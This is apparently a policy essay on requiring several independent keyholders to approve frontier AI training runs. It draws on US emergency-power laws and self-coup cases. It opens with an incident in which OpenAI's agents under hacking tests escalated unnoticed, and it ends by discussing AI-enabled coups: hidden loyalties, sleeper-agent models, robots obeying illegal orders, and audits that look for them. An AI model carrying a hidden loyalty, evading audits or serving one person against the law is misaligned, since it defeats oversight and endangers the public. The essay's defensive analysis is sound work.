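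OpenAI could have acted weeks earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to the same hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took an internal software server offline after finding that someone had gained administrator control of it. The company resumed hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

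This incident is good evidence that a stop has to be fast, since a committee that met two days later would have missed the whole escalation. It is weaker evidence that an outsider needs the power to order one. OpenAI had the authority to order a stop on 27 June and decided not to. An outsider with the same authority would have helped only if they had received the same alert and judged it differently. The agents were also being tested at the time, so a power to stop only training would not have covered them.

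The aftermath supports the worry about letting training start. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut the models down, then found another saved version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July. If a company can overlook a copy on its own machines, a court that orders it to delete a model can't be sure the company has found every copy.

### Wiretaps without a court order

The usual objection to any exception is that it will be used so often that the rule no longer matters. Justice Robert Jackson made a version of this objection in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes his warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". We can test the objection against three American laws that let the executive act first and answer to another branch later.

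The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires an order from the surveillance court before the government wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize the wiretap alone, but must tell one of the court's judges at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, or the government never applies, the wiretap has to end and officials cannot use the recordings as evidence. They also cannot use what they learned about an American for any other purpose, unless the attorney general finds that it points to a threat of death or serious injury.

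Congress has extended this exception twice, from 24 hours to 72 hours in 2001 and then to seven days in 2008. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in 2003 that he had approved more than 170 emergency wiretaps and searches since the September 11 attacks, over three times as many as his predecessors had approved in 23 years. The law still required each one to go to a judge within days.

The serious breach of the Act happened outside the exception. From October 2001, President George W. Bush had the National Security Agency intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court order. His lawyers argued that Congress had permitted this when it authorized military force that September, and that the Constitution allowed it anyway. The program became public in December 2005, and the administration brought it under the surveillance court only in January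 2007. In 2008 Congress shielded the phone companies that had cooperated from lawsuits.

### Sixty days of hostilities

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973. A president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must report to Congress within 48 hours. If Congress does not authorize the operation within 60 days, the president must withdraw the forces, with up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it.

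Presidents have mostly avoided the 60-day deadline by disputing whether it applies. American forces began bombing Libya in March 2011, and the operation continued until the end of October without authorization from Congress. President Obama's lawyers said that it did not amount to "hostilities" because it involved no ground troops and little risk to Americans. The Trump administration made a similar argument in late 2025 about its strikes on alleged drug boats. No judge has ever enforced the deadline. When members of Congress sued over the 78-day air war in Kosovo in 1999, the courts dismissed the case because the members lacked standing.

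### Forty-seven national emergencies

In the 1970s a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which requires a president who declares an emergency to publish the declaration and name the legal powers it activates. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026).

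Far more than four national emergencies are now in effect. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations since the Act, with renewals up to June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them in the preceding year. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a slightly different total. The oldest of the 47 dates from 14 November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. More than half were over 11 years old, and ten dated from 2001 or earlier.

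Automatic expiry has ended some emergencies, such as the one declared over swine flu in 2009. But the yearly deadline is a formality when a president wants to keep a power. A 1995 emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and the president then renewed it as usual.

Presidents have also put old emergencies to new uses, including oversight of the computing used for AI. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over malicious hacking from abroad. In January 2021 President Trump relied on it to direct that cloud providers verify their foreign customers, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI also called for reports of those customers' large training runs.

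The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. After the Chadha ruling in 1983 made such resolutions unenforceable, Congress amended the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against a president's wishes now takes two-thirds of each house instead of a simple majority. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248–181 vote to override him fell 38 votes short. The only emergency on the Brennan Center's list that Congress has ended by law is the one for COVID-19, in April 2023, and President Biden signed that resolution.

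### Tariffs that stood for a year

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president use economic powers, such as freezing foreign property, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. In February 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and imposed tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over trade deficits and put a tariff of at least 10% on imports from nearly every country. No president had used the law for tariffs before.

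On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority found that this does not include the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Three of the six justices in the majority added that Congress must say so clearly when it delegates such an important power, even in an emergency statute.

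By the time of the final ruling, the earliest of these tariffs had been in place for just over a year, and the worldwide ones for more than ten months. A trade court had ruled against them in May 2025, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed. The president ended them on the day of the final ruling and announced a temporary 10% surcharge under a trade law that no president had used before, according to *BACKGROUND to IEEPA Tariffs and Sec. 122 Tariffs* (2026). A month later, he renewed the trade-deficit emergency.

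Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a separate opinion, quoted in Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026), that a president can veto Congress's attempt to take a power back. He raised the problem again in the FTC case. *Delegation Running Ratchet*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, adds that Congress needs only a bare majority to hand the power over. A Lawfare article argues that Congress has other ways to resist a president, and Gorsuch mentions its control over spending. But the tariffs ended because a few businesses and a dozen states sued, not because Congress used any of these other means.

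### Why the wiretap rule held better

| Law | If the other branch does nothing | Who can enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | The wiretap ends within seven days | A judge, in every case |
| War Powers Resolution | Forces must leave after 60 days, or 90 | Nobody has managed to |
| National Emergencies Act | The emergency lasts as long as the president renews it | Two-thirds of both houses, or a court if someone harmed by an order sues |

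Under the first two laws, the action has to stop if the other branch says nothing. This shared default alone cannot explain why one deadline works much better than the other.

How the clock starts seems to matter more. The attorney general starts the clock on a wiretap by telling a judge, so it is hard to argue later that it never started. If the court doesn't approve the wiretap, the people who wanted it also lose the use of what they collected, while a president who keeps bombing past the 60-day limit loses nothing comparable.

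There are reasons to discount this comparison. A single wiretap matters much less to a president than a war, and a training run that a president badly wanted would be more like the war. When President Bush wanted surveillance on a large scale, he ignored the Act. The system is also secret, so missed deadlines might never come to light.

### One keyholder may stop a run

Any one keyholder should be able to stop a run, provided that the stop lapses after seven days unless a second keyholder confirms it. Under a 2-of-3 rule, blocking a run already takes two refusals, so the exception would only let one keyholder block one alone for up to a week.

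The drawback is more false alarms. With the invented error rates used earlier, at least one of the three keyholders would stop a safe run 27% of the time, the same rate as if all three had to approve. But most of these stops would last only a week, because two keyholders would wrongly object to the same safe run only 2.8% of the time.

A president who controlled the agency could use this power to slow a rival. The statute should therefore bar a keyholder from stopping the same run twice on the same evidence. It could also make the government pay for the idle chips if nobody confirms the stop. But that might discourage an honest official from acting on a weak warning, like the one of 27 June, so it would be safer to cap the payment or leave it out for the first stop.

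Letting the stop expire has a drawback here too, since a dangerous run would resume if the second keyholder was merely slow. The statute could avoid this by keeping the stop in force for a limited time while a court decides, as ARI's blueprint does.

### Nobody may start a run alone

An emergency exception to a 2-of-3 rule hardly needs to lower the number of approvals, because two keyholders are already enough and judges can rule on urgent warrants within hours. The exception could shorten the review instead. The case for an exception is stronger under a default ban that only a new law can lift, because Congress may be in recess. Under such a ban, Congress could let the agency and a judge jointly approve a small run before a vote.

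"Small" has to mean a limit on compute, because a developer could get around a time limit by using more chips. In seven days, 50,000 chips of the kind priced earlier could do about 9% of a 10^26-operation run. Half a million could do about 90%, which is over four times the estimate for GPT-4. A cap of 10^24 operations would allow substantial fine-tuning of an existing model. A developer using 50,000 chips would reach it after about 19 hours of computing, whether or not those hours were consecutive.

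A compute cap is harder to manipulate than a time limit. The National Emergencies Act gives members of Congress a way to force a vote after a set number of days, but in March 2025 the House majority passed a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count toward that number for the February tariff emergencies. If engineers can make renewable chip licenses secure, the exception could end without a count of days, because the chips would stop when the compute allowance ran out. The Iranian emergency that lapsed in 2018 had no such mechanism, and its lapse made little practical difference.

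### Notice, approval afterwards and renewal

Every keyholder should learn of an emergency stop or start at the same moment, as a judge does with a wiretap. This takes almost no effort, because a signing machine can send the others a copy of the order before it issues a license. It also makes one person's misjudgment less likely to settle the matter. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the test could go on, and in early July its incident managers still did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication.

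An emergency start should also need full approval within a fixed time afterwards, and the statute should state what happens to the model if approval fails. The ban on using information from a failed wiretap application is a better guide than Britain's urgent warrants, under which whatever an agency did before a refusal remains lawful. An equivalent ban would forbid anyone to run, copy or fine-tune the model, or to train another model on its outputs. A court-appointed custodian would hold the weights while inspectors looked for other copies, and would then destroy them.

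Keyholders who review a run afterwards would be biased toward approving it, because refusal would mean destroying a finished and probably useful model. They should approve it only if they find that the emergency was real and that the developer stayed within the cap, and they should not consider the model's usefulness. Even with this rule, a later Congress could excuse everyone involved, as it excused phone companies in 2008 for assisting warrantless wiretapping.

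The record of the National Emergencies Act is reason enough to bar the office that invoked the exception from renewing it. In the United States, the ban would have to cover every official whom the president can dismiss, since a president could otherwise use the exception through the agency and renew it through the auditor. Only a court or a new law could then renew it. Germany has a similar limit on sending soldiers abroad. The government can send them in an emergency, but it must bring them home if parliament refuses its consent.

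A narrow exception is of little use if the executive can use a broader one in another law. The tariff ruling left the rest of the 1977 law in place, so a president can still use it to block transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Several AI developers have foreign investors, and a president might try to use this power to stop one of them without asking any keyholder. The statute should therefore say that its own exception is the only emergency power to start or stop a run, although President Bush bypassed a similar clause in the surveillance law in 2001.

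A court could enforce the clause if a case reached it in time. The tariff litigation took about a year, long enough to finish four consecutive eleven-week training runs. Disputes about an emergency start should go straight to a named court that must rule within days, and the chips should stay idle until it does.

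## Which branch does a self-coup neutralize first?

In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful power, usually by disabling the other branches of government. A leader who cannot get another branch's consent to train a frontier AI model may try to disable that branch instead. No leader has done this to control AI training, but leaders have closed legislatures, packed courts and dismissed auditors for other reasons, and those cases show which of the bodies that must consent would probably be disabled first.

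### Sudden and gradual takeovers

*The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) defines a self-coup as a chief executive's effort to keep or expand power by interfering with another branch or shutting it down. The chief executive must start the effort, and it must be organized, illegal and coercive. An ordinary coup targets the chief executive, so the widely used list of coups that Powell and Thyne (2011) started leaves out attacks by leaders on the rest of their own government.

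In 2016 the political scientist Nancy Bermeo described a slower process she calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on the office one at a time, mostly by legal means. For example, a friendly majority passes a law that gives the leader more say over the courts, or voters approve a new constitution in a referendum. The result can be much the same as that of a self-coup, but there is no single event for opponents to resist.

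### From 31 cases to 495

Researchers disagree about how many self-coups there have been, because they draw the line between the two processes in different places.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Self-coups, successful or not | 1951–2021 | 31 |
| Goldsmith | Rapid, illegitimate power grabs by sitting leaders | 1950–2022 | 147 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Any takeover by a sitting leader, sudden or gradual | 1918–2019 | 495 |
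| van Lit and van Ham | Periods in which a government eroded its own country's democracy | 1990–2023 | 53 |
| Cline Center | All coups and coup plots, including self-coups | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 |

Baturo and Tolstrup's *Incumbent takeovers* (2023) has the longest list of takeovers, which combines 11 existing datasets with their own research. It covers 495 events involving 279 leaders in 132 countries, including both democracies and dictatorships. Closing a parliament and getting around a term limit both count as takeovers.

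Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counted as self-coups only sudden and illegal moves in which the leader took a direct part. He rejected 90 other candidates that did not fully meet his criteria, yet his total is almost five times that of Pion-Berlin and colleagues for nearly the same years. He says that scholars disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened.

The largest registry, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, includes attacks on any branch at the top of a national government. Its category for self-coups, "auto-coups", covers cases in which a chief executive illegally assumes extraordinary powers, takes over another branch's powers or leaves that branch powerless. Of the registry's 1,161 events, 472 succeeded, 408 failed and 281 were plots that nobody carried out. About 54% of attempted coups succeeded, but this figure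 combines self-coups with attempts to overthrow the leader.

Even a single well-documented event can be hard to classify. Within weeks of the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the Cline Center labeled it an attempted coup. The center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) added the label "attempted auto-coup," citing testimony to Congress and other evidence that President Trump had been actively involved in trying to displace Congress's authority to certify the election. It also kept the label "dissident coup" for the groups that had planned the assault on their own account. Trump denies wrongdoing.

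Pion-Berlin and colleagues give the best figures for success rates by type of government. Self-coups succeeded in 18 of 21 cases under a dictatorship, both cases under a parliamentary democracy, and two of seven under a presidential democracy. If the seven presidential cases were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Still, it seems safe to say that self-coups by democratic presidents fail much more often than those by dictators, perhaps because a dictator's legislature and courts had little power to begin with.

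Goldsmith's data also record the target and method of each event, while the Cline Center says its data identify the outcome, the type of initiator and the fate of the deposed leader. Individual cases are more informative about the order in which self-coups neutralize the branches.

### The same president, fifteen months apart

Many people assume that a sudden self-coup starts with the legislature and a gradual takeover starts with the courts. El Salvador is a good test of this assumption because President Nayib Bukele tried both.

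In February 2020, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador walked into the Legislative Assembly with about 50 armed soldiers and police. His new party held no seats there, and lawmakers were delaying a loan for his security plan. He gave them a week to approve it and said he would otherwise call a popular insurrection and dissolve the Assembly. A few days later the Supreme Court ruled that he had violated the constitution, and he withdrew the threat.

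A year later Bukele's party won 56 of the Assembly's 84 seats. On 1 May 2021, at the new Assembly's first session, 64 members voted to remove the attorney general and all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that rules on the constitution. The judges ruled the same evening that their removal was unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the building anyway. In September the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid.

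The president and the constitution were the same. The main difference was that he now controlled the legislature, so he no longer had reason to threaten it and could use it to replace the court. This fits the political scientist Gretchen Helmke's argument, which Pion-Berlin and colleagues discuss, that presidents are most tempted by a self-coup when their party is in the minority and cannot build a coalition.

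It also fits most of the other cases. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori's party had only a small share of the seats in Congress when he closed it in 1992. In Indonesia, Abdurrahman Wahid faced removal by a hostile assembly when he tried to dissolve it in 2001. In South Korea, opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats when Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in 2024. In Hungary, by contrast, Viktor Orbán won two-thirds of parliament in 2010, left it open, and had it change the rules for choosing constitutional judges and add four seats to their court.

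Where courts appear to lose their independence first, the legislature has usually stopped being a check already, after an election that nobody would call a coup. The common view is therefore right about which branch the leader attacks first but misleading about which check is lost first. Under a concurrence rule, the legislature's independent veto can be lost before anyone has broken a law.

Venezuela's government neutralized the Supreme Tribunal before the legislature, but it could do so only because it controlled the legislature at the time. In 2004 a legislative majority loyal to President Hugo Chávez enlarged the tribunal from 20 judges to 32, and the new seats went largely to government supporters. After the opposition won the legislature in December 2015, the tribunal struck down its laws and in March 2017 briefly took over its powers.

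### Cases that break the pattern

The table sets out six cases by what the leader, or the leader's allies, attacked first.

| Case | First target | What came next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, April 1992 | Congress and the courts | The comptroller general, within days | Succeeded |
| Guatemala, May 1993 | Congress and the highest courts, on the same day | The Constitutional Court kept working | Failed in a week |
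| Ecuador, April 2005 | Supreme Court | Congress removed the president | Failed in days |
| El Salvador, May 2021 | Constitutional judges and attorney general | A third of lower judges, forced to retire that year | Succeeded |
| Tunisia, July 2021 | Parliament and the prime minister | The anti-corruption agency in August, then the judges' council in February 2022 | Succeeded |
| South Korea, December 2024 | Election commission and National Assembly | The Assembly voted martial law down | Failed in six hours |

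Three sudden attempts targeted the courts, either alone or together with the legislature. In Ecuador, President Lucio Gutiérrez dissolved the Supreme Court. A friendly majority in Congress had replaced most of its judges the previous December, but he had since lost that majority, and Congress voted him out within days of the dissolution. In Guatemala, President Jorge Serrano announced that he was dissolving Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court together. Fujimori did much the same in Peru, dismissing 13 Supreme Court judges and the whole constitutional tribunal in the same month.

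In South Korea, soldiers entered the offices of the National Election Commission within minutes of Yoon's announcement of martial law, more than an hour before helicopters landed troops at the Assembly. Yoon later said he had wanted to check the commission's computers for evidence of election fraud. Few people would call the commission a branch of government, but it was among the first targets because it held something the president wanted. An auditor with copies of a developer's model weights or security plans could be targeted for the same reason.

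The Gambia does not fit this pattern, because its president did not have to attack either the legislature or the Supreme Court. After losing the election of December 2016, President Yahya Jammeh refused to accept the result and declared a state of emergency. The legislature, which his party controlled, extended his term by three months. He also petitioned the Supreme Court to overturn the result, but the court had too few judges to hear the case because he had left its seats empty.

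Tunisia had a similar gap. The 2014 constitution called for a constitutional court, but quarrels among the parties had kept parliament from agreeing on its members. President Kais Saied therefore did not have to disable that court before suspending parliament, and no court could rule on whether he had the power to do so. The article he relied on required parliament to remain in session throughout.

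### What the measurements of decline add

Gradual takeovers can't be studied through the events of a single night, so researchers use yearly ratings such as those from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to score each country's institutions. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt et al., 2022) compares 31 of V-Dem's indicators in pairs, across 69 periods of democratic decline since 1900, to see which tended to fall first.

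They found that checks by other state bodies, such as legislatures, courts and watchdogs, tend to weaken first, followed by pressure from the media and civil society, and then elections. They also found that a decline usually ended in the collapse of democracy when it began with the loss of executive oversight, the legislature's ability to investigate, or the election authority's independence. V-Dem's measure of executive oversight covers bodies outside the legislature, such as a comptroller general, a prosecutor or an ombudsman. These are the closest match in the data to the auditor in a concurrence rule, so the auditor would be among the first keyholders to watch.

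A revision, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), finds the same overall order in 63 episodes up to 2022, with remarkably similar results whether or not democracy survived. However, its summary does not repeat the claim about the three early losses, so that claim calls for some caution.

Two other studies also found a different order, in which decline most often starts with civil liberties, the media and civil society. Van Lit and van Ham (2025), who cite these studies in *The would-be autocrats' toolkit*, suggest that leaders choose their targets according to circumstances. They collected more than 400 actions from case studies of governments that undermined democracy and sorted them into seven methods, including infiltration (putting loyalists into an institution), evasion and duplication.

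A government can neutralize a branch by duplication, leaving the original body untouched but setting up a parallel institution that can overrule it. Venezuela did this in 2017, when a new constituent assembly made up of government supporters took over lawmaking from the opposition-controlled legislature. A president who disliked the auditor's findings might create a second auditor and tell the agency to accept its signature instead. The statute, and any chips that check signatures, would therefore have to identify each keyholder precisely.

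Another problem is that all of these studies start from countries where democracy declined. Van Lit, in a working paper for the V-Dem Institute, observes that researchers rarely compare these countries with similar ones where it did not. Auditors may lose their independence in many countries where nothing worse happens, so an auditor's dismissal is a warning sign of unknown reliability.

### Seventeen watchdogs dismissed in one evening

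A recent US example shows how quickly a president can remove an auditor. Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside federal departments. The president can dismiss them, but a law that Congress strengthened in 2022 requires 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed, case-specific reasons.

On the night of 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons that the law requires, and the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for them.

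Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge in Washington, held that the dismissals had plainly broken the law. But she refused to reinstate the officials while the case went on, reasoning that the president could then give Congress the 30 days' notice and lawfully dismiss them again.

The ruling took eight months and reinstated nobody. A notice period protects an auditor only if the dismissal cannot take effect until the period ends. A concurrence statute could keep a dismissed auditor's key valid for those 30 days and bar anyone else from signing in the auditor's place until then. After the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the president's power to dismiss officials, a court might strike down even that.

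The offices stayed open under acting heads, and a keyholder's office can still sign under a new head. If the president dismisses the auditor on Friday and an acting auditor approves a run on Monday, the run will still have the required number of approvals on file.

### Why the Korean vote worked

Yoon announced martial law at about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The military commander soon banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police blocked the gates, and some lawmakers, including the speaker, climbed the fence. Staff piled up furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers to hold back the soldiers inside the building. At about 1 a.m., the 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30 a.m.

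South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it, which means 151 of its 300 members. The vote to lift President Yoon's martial law would have failed if soldiers had kept out 40 of the 190 members who got in. Eighteen of those present belonged to Yoon's own party, which may have been less loyal than he expected. The 172 opposition members present were enough for a majority, but the 18 votes from his party made it harder for him to dismiss the result as a partisan maneuver.

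Whether a legislative majority counted depended on physical access to the building. In Peru, tanks surrounded Congress and kept everyone out. Members met elsewhere and swore in the vice president as president, but no soldier obeyed him. In Tunisia, soldiers turned the speaker away from parliament's gates on the first night. Eight months later, 116 of the 217 members, a majority, met online and voted to cancel President Saied's emergency measures, but he dissolved parliament within hours.

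The Assembly also had a power it could use alone, because the constitution required neither the president's signature on the vote nor a prior court ruling. Guatemala's Constitutional Court had a comparable power in 1993. Although Serrano had dissolved the court, its judges met and declared his decrees void on the day he issued them, without waiting for anyone to sue. The electoral tribunal then refused to organize the election he wanted for a new assembly. Neither Congress nor the American courts could stop a president as quickly alone, since a joint resolution needs the president's signature and courts can't act until someone sues.

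A court ruling can't stop a self-coup unless someone enforces it. Guatemala's Constitutional Court ruled against the president's self-coup in 1993 on the day he announced it. El Salvador's constitutional judges ruled just as quickly against their own removal in 2021, but they were replaced anyway.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues think the army decides whether a self-coup succeeds. Among their democratic cases, every leader who shut down another branch had military support, as in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru. All the failed attempts lacked it except El Salvador's in 2020, when soldiers followed Bukele into the legislative chamber but the attempt still failed, at least until the next election.

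On 6 January 2021 no American commander supported the attack on the Capitol. Six days later the heads of the armed services told their forces that disrupting the constitutional process was against the law. But Congress had been weakly protected, and the Capitol's defenders waited hours for the National Guard, which in Washington answers to the president instead of a governor. Members returned to the chamber that night and finished counting the votes.

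The army's choice may be less of an independent cause than it looks, because officers prefer to back the side they expect to win and pay attention to what courts and legislatures do. Guatemala's army went along with Serrano at first. After the court ruled against him, while business leaders were abandoning him and the United States was threatening the country's trade privileges, the army turned against him and enforced the ruling. In The Gambia, Jammeh left only when troops from neighboring countries entered.

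In South Korea, the soldiers did not refuse outright, but they made little effort to obey. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and his men did not do it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police. O'Keefe fears that an obedient AI system would lack this kind of reluctance.

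That court had nearly been unable to act. It had only six of its nine judges on the night of martial law, because the parties had not agreed on three replacements. Removing a president takes six votes, so a single dissent would have saved Yoon. The acting president refused to appoint the Assembly's nominees, so the Assembly impeached him too, and his successor appointed two of the three. The court then voted 8–0 to remove Yoon.

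### Ranking the keyholders

The list below ranks the keyholders from easiest to hardest to disable. The ranking is an inference from these cases and the American rulings, and it treats a legislature as two different keyholders, depending on who controls it.

| Keyholder | How a leader disables it | Whose help the leader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | An order, or dismissal of its head | Nobody's |
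| Auditor | Dismissal, an acting replacement, or closure | A replacement, or a few police officers |
| Legislature led by the leader's party | Party loyalty | The party's members |
| Court | New judges, empty seats, or disobedience | Usually a legislative majority for new judges, and only officials for disobedience |
| Legislature led by opponents | Closure | Soldiers and police, in public |

A self-coup neutralizes the permitting agency first because the agency is supposed to obey the chief executive. In the United States, a president can now lawfully dismiss the agency's head for refusing a permit.

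An auditor outside the executive would last longer than one inside it, but few auditors could resist being locked out of their offices. Peru's comptroller general lost her post within days of the self-coup, and in August 2021 Tunisian police cleared the headquarters of the anti-corruption agency. An auditor also has fewer defenders than a parliament. Crowds went to the National Assembly in Seoul on the night of martial law, but a crowd seems unlikely to form outside an audit office.

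A legislature that the leader's party controls is easier to capture than a court, since the leader may not have to do anything. Party loyalty has limits, as when 18 members of Yoon's party voted against him. But they were voting against martial law on live television, and a vote on a company's training permit would attract much less attention.

The court's position is the least certain. Removing an American federal judge takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate, but adding seats to a court takes only an ordinary law. El Salvador's judges had fixed terms and constitutional protection, yet the legislature removed them in one evening, so a court's independence depends a good deal on the legislature's. A leader without a friendly legislature can still ignore court rulings. After Saied dismissed 57 judges in June 2022, an administrative court suspended the dismissals of most of them, and the government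 did not reinstate those judges.

A government gains less by ignoring a judge who holds a key for signing training licenses than by ignoring an ordinary court. It can disobey a court order and still get what it wants, but it cannot get a missing signature by ignoring the judge. This advantage exists only if the chips themselves check for signatures, because paper permits depend on the executive to enforce them.

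A self-coup neutralizes an opposition-held legislature last because disabling it takes visible force. Such a legislature is still vulnerable. Fujimori and Saied both disabled theirs, and many Peruvians and Tunisians welcomed it. Polls after Peru's self-coup showed about 80% approval.

The difference between closing a branch and capturing it matters more for training runs than for most uses of power, because a closed legislature cannot approve anything. If the law counts silence as refusal, a leader who shuts the legislature blocks new runs. To authorize one, the leader has to replace the members with people who will approve it. Fujimori took seven months to hold an election for a new congress, in which his supporters won a majority, while Bukele's new judges replaced the old ones in one night.

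If the fear is that a leader will train a dangerous model, a gradual takeover is a greater threat than a sudden self-coup. By the time the leader asks for approval, every official who must consent may be properly appointed and willing to do so. A sudden self-coup is better suited to stopping a rival's training run, since it may be enough for one required body to fail to respond.

This argument fails if the leader can seize the means of signing. If a machine in the legislature's building signs for the members, soldiers who take the building may also get the legislature's key. The members could avoid this by splitting the key among themselves with a threshold signature and storing the shares in different places. The Korean vote depended on 151 members getting into one room. Withdrawing consent should not require that, so the statute could let a much smaller number of members suspend the legislature's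 key from wherever they are. Approving a run would still take the full majority.

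## Would shared authority stop a leader from seizing power with AI?

Soldiers and officials decided the outcome of many of the self-coups described above by obeying, refusing or stalling. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader with advanced enough AI might not need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategic planning. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

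"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three developments that would make a coup easier. AI that obeys one person could replace a government's staff, a developer could build a hidden loyalty into its models, or a small group could have sole access to the strongest models.

Nobody can measure how likely such a coup is. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the risk for the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". He reasoned from two steps with a chance of roughly 40% each, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether to add the risks from presidents and company leaders together. The case for or against a particular safeguard does not depend on this figure.

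### Staff who obey one person

Davidson and his coauthors describe how a country might replace the people who can refuse orders, even if no one is planning a coup. In their scenario, the army buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander in chief, and the developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots would then carry out an illegal order. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that current US law might allow the military to program its robots to follow only the president's instructions.

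Whom a model obeys depends largely on what developers do after the main training run. They write a model specification, which describes how the model should behave, and train the model to follow it. Since this fine-tuning stays far below the threshold, a government could take a model that the keyholders had approved and retrain it to put the president first.

A permit could close part of this gap. The keyholders could ask for the model's specification with the application, approve only models designed to put the law above any person's orders, and cancel the permit if the developer changed that priority. The statute would have to include this condition, because a court could hardly refuse a training run over a legal design. But the condition would not cover models trained before the law took effect, or foreign models that anyone can download and adapt.

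Joint authorization would be more effective against a leader who needs a new model, perhaps because the existing ones refuse to help. If a president's office wanted a model trained from the start to serve the ruling party, it would have to describe the training run to a court and a legislature, or train the model illegally in a large data center that is hard to hide. Even a few months of questions might delay the run until after an election.

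### Loyalties that a developer hides

A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users while advancing someone else's interests. In a scenario Forethought describes, the chief executive of an AI company replaces its researchers with obedient AI and orders it to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation builds the loyalty into the next, until the army is using models that carry it. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But in April 2025, Davidson and his coauthors thought it would be very hard to slip such deception into a prominent model unnoticed, because it was basic and took a lot of technical work.

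A training permit alone would not stop a leader from having a model secretly trained to be loyal to them. The application would not mention the loyalty, and a chip that counts operations would not detect what the training data contained. The branches approving the run could find the loyalty only by inspecting the model and its training process, during and after the run.

What auditors could find would depend heavily on their access. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues that Forethought cites, several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Davidson and his coauthors would also give auditors the model's internal workings, the training code and its change history, and logs of how developers used AI. Even this might not be enough if the developer's AI was far stronger than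 the auditors'. If auditors borrowed the developer's AI, it might have the same loyalty they were looking for, so inspections would have to start before the first compromised generation of AI.

Keyholders could also help protect a model after training. Davidson and his coauthors suggest computing a hash of the weights as soon as training ends and storing it in several safe places. If each keyholder kept a copy, any of them could check that the model a ministry was running was the one they had approved. A match would show that nobody had altered the weights since training ended, but the check would not detect a loyalty the model acquired during training. Developers would also have to register every legitimate update.

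### Models that only a few people can use

Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to compete at the frontier, and a government could merge them into one. Fewer people inside each company could also have access to its models, as AI takes over the researchers' jobs and executives demand unrestricted use for themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a model as efficient as the human brain. A permit to train the model would not limit how many copies the company ran or who gave them orders.

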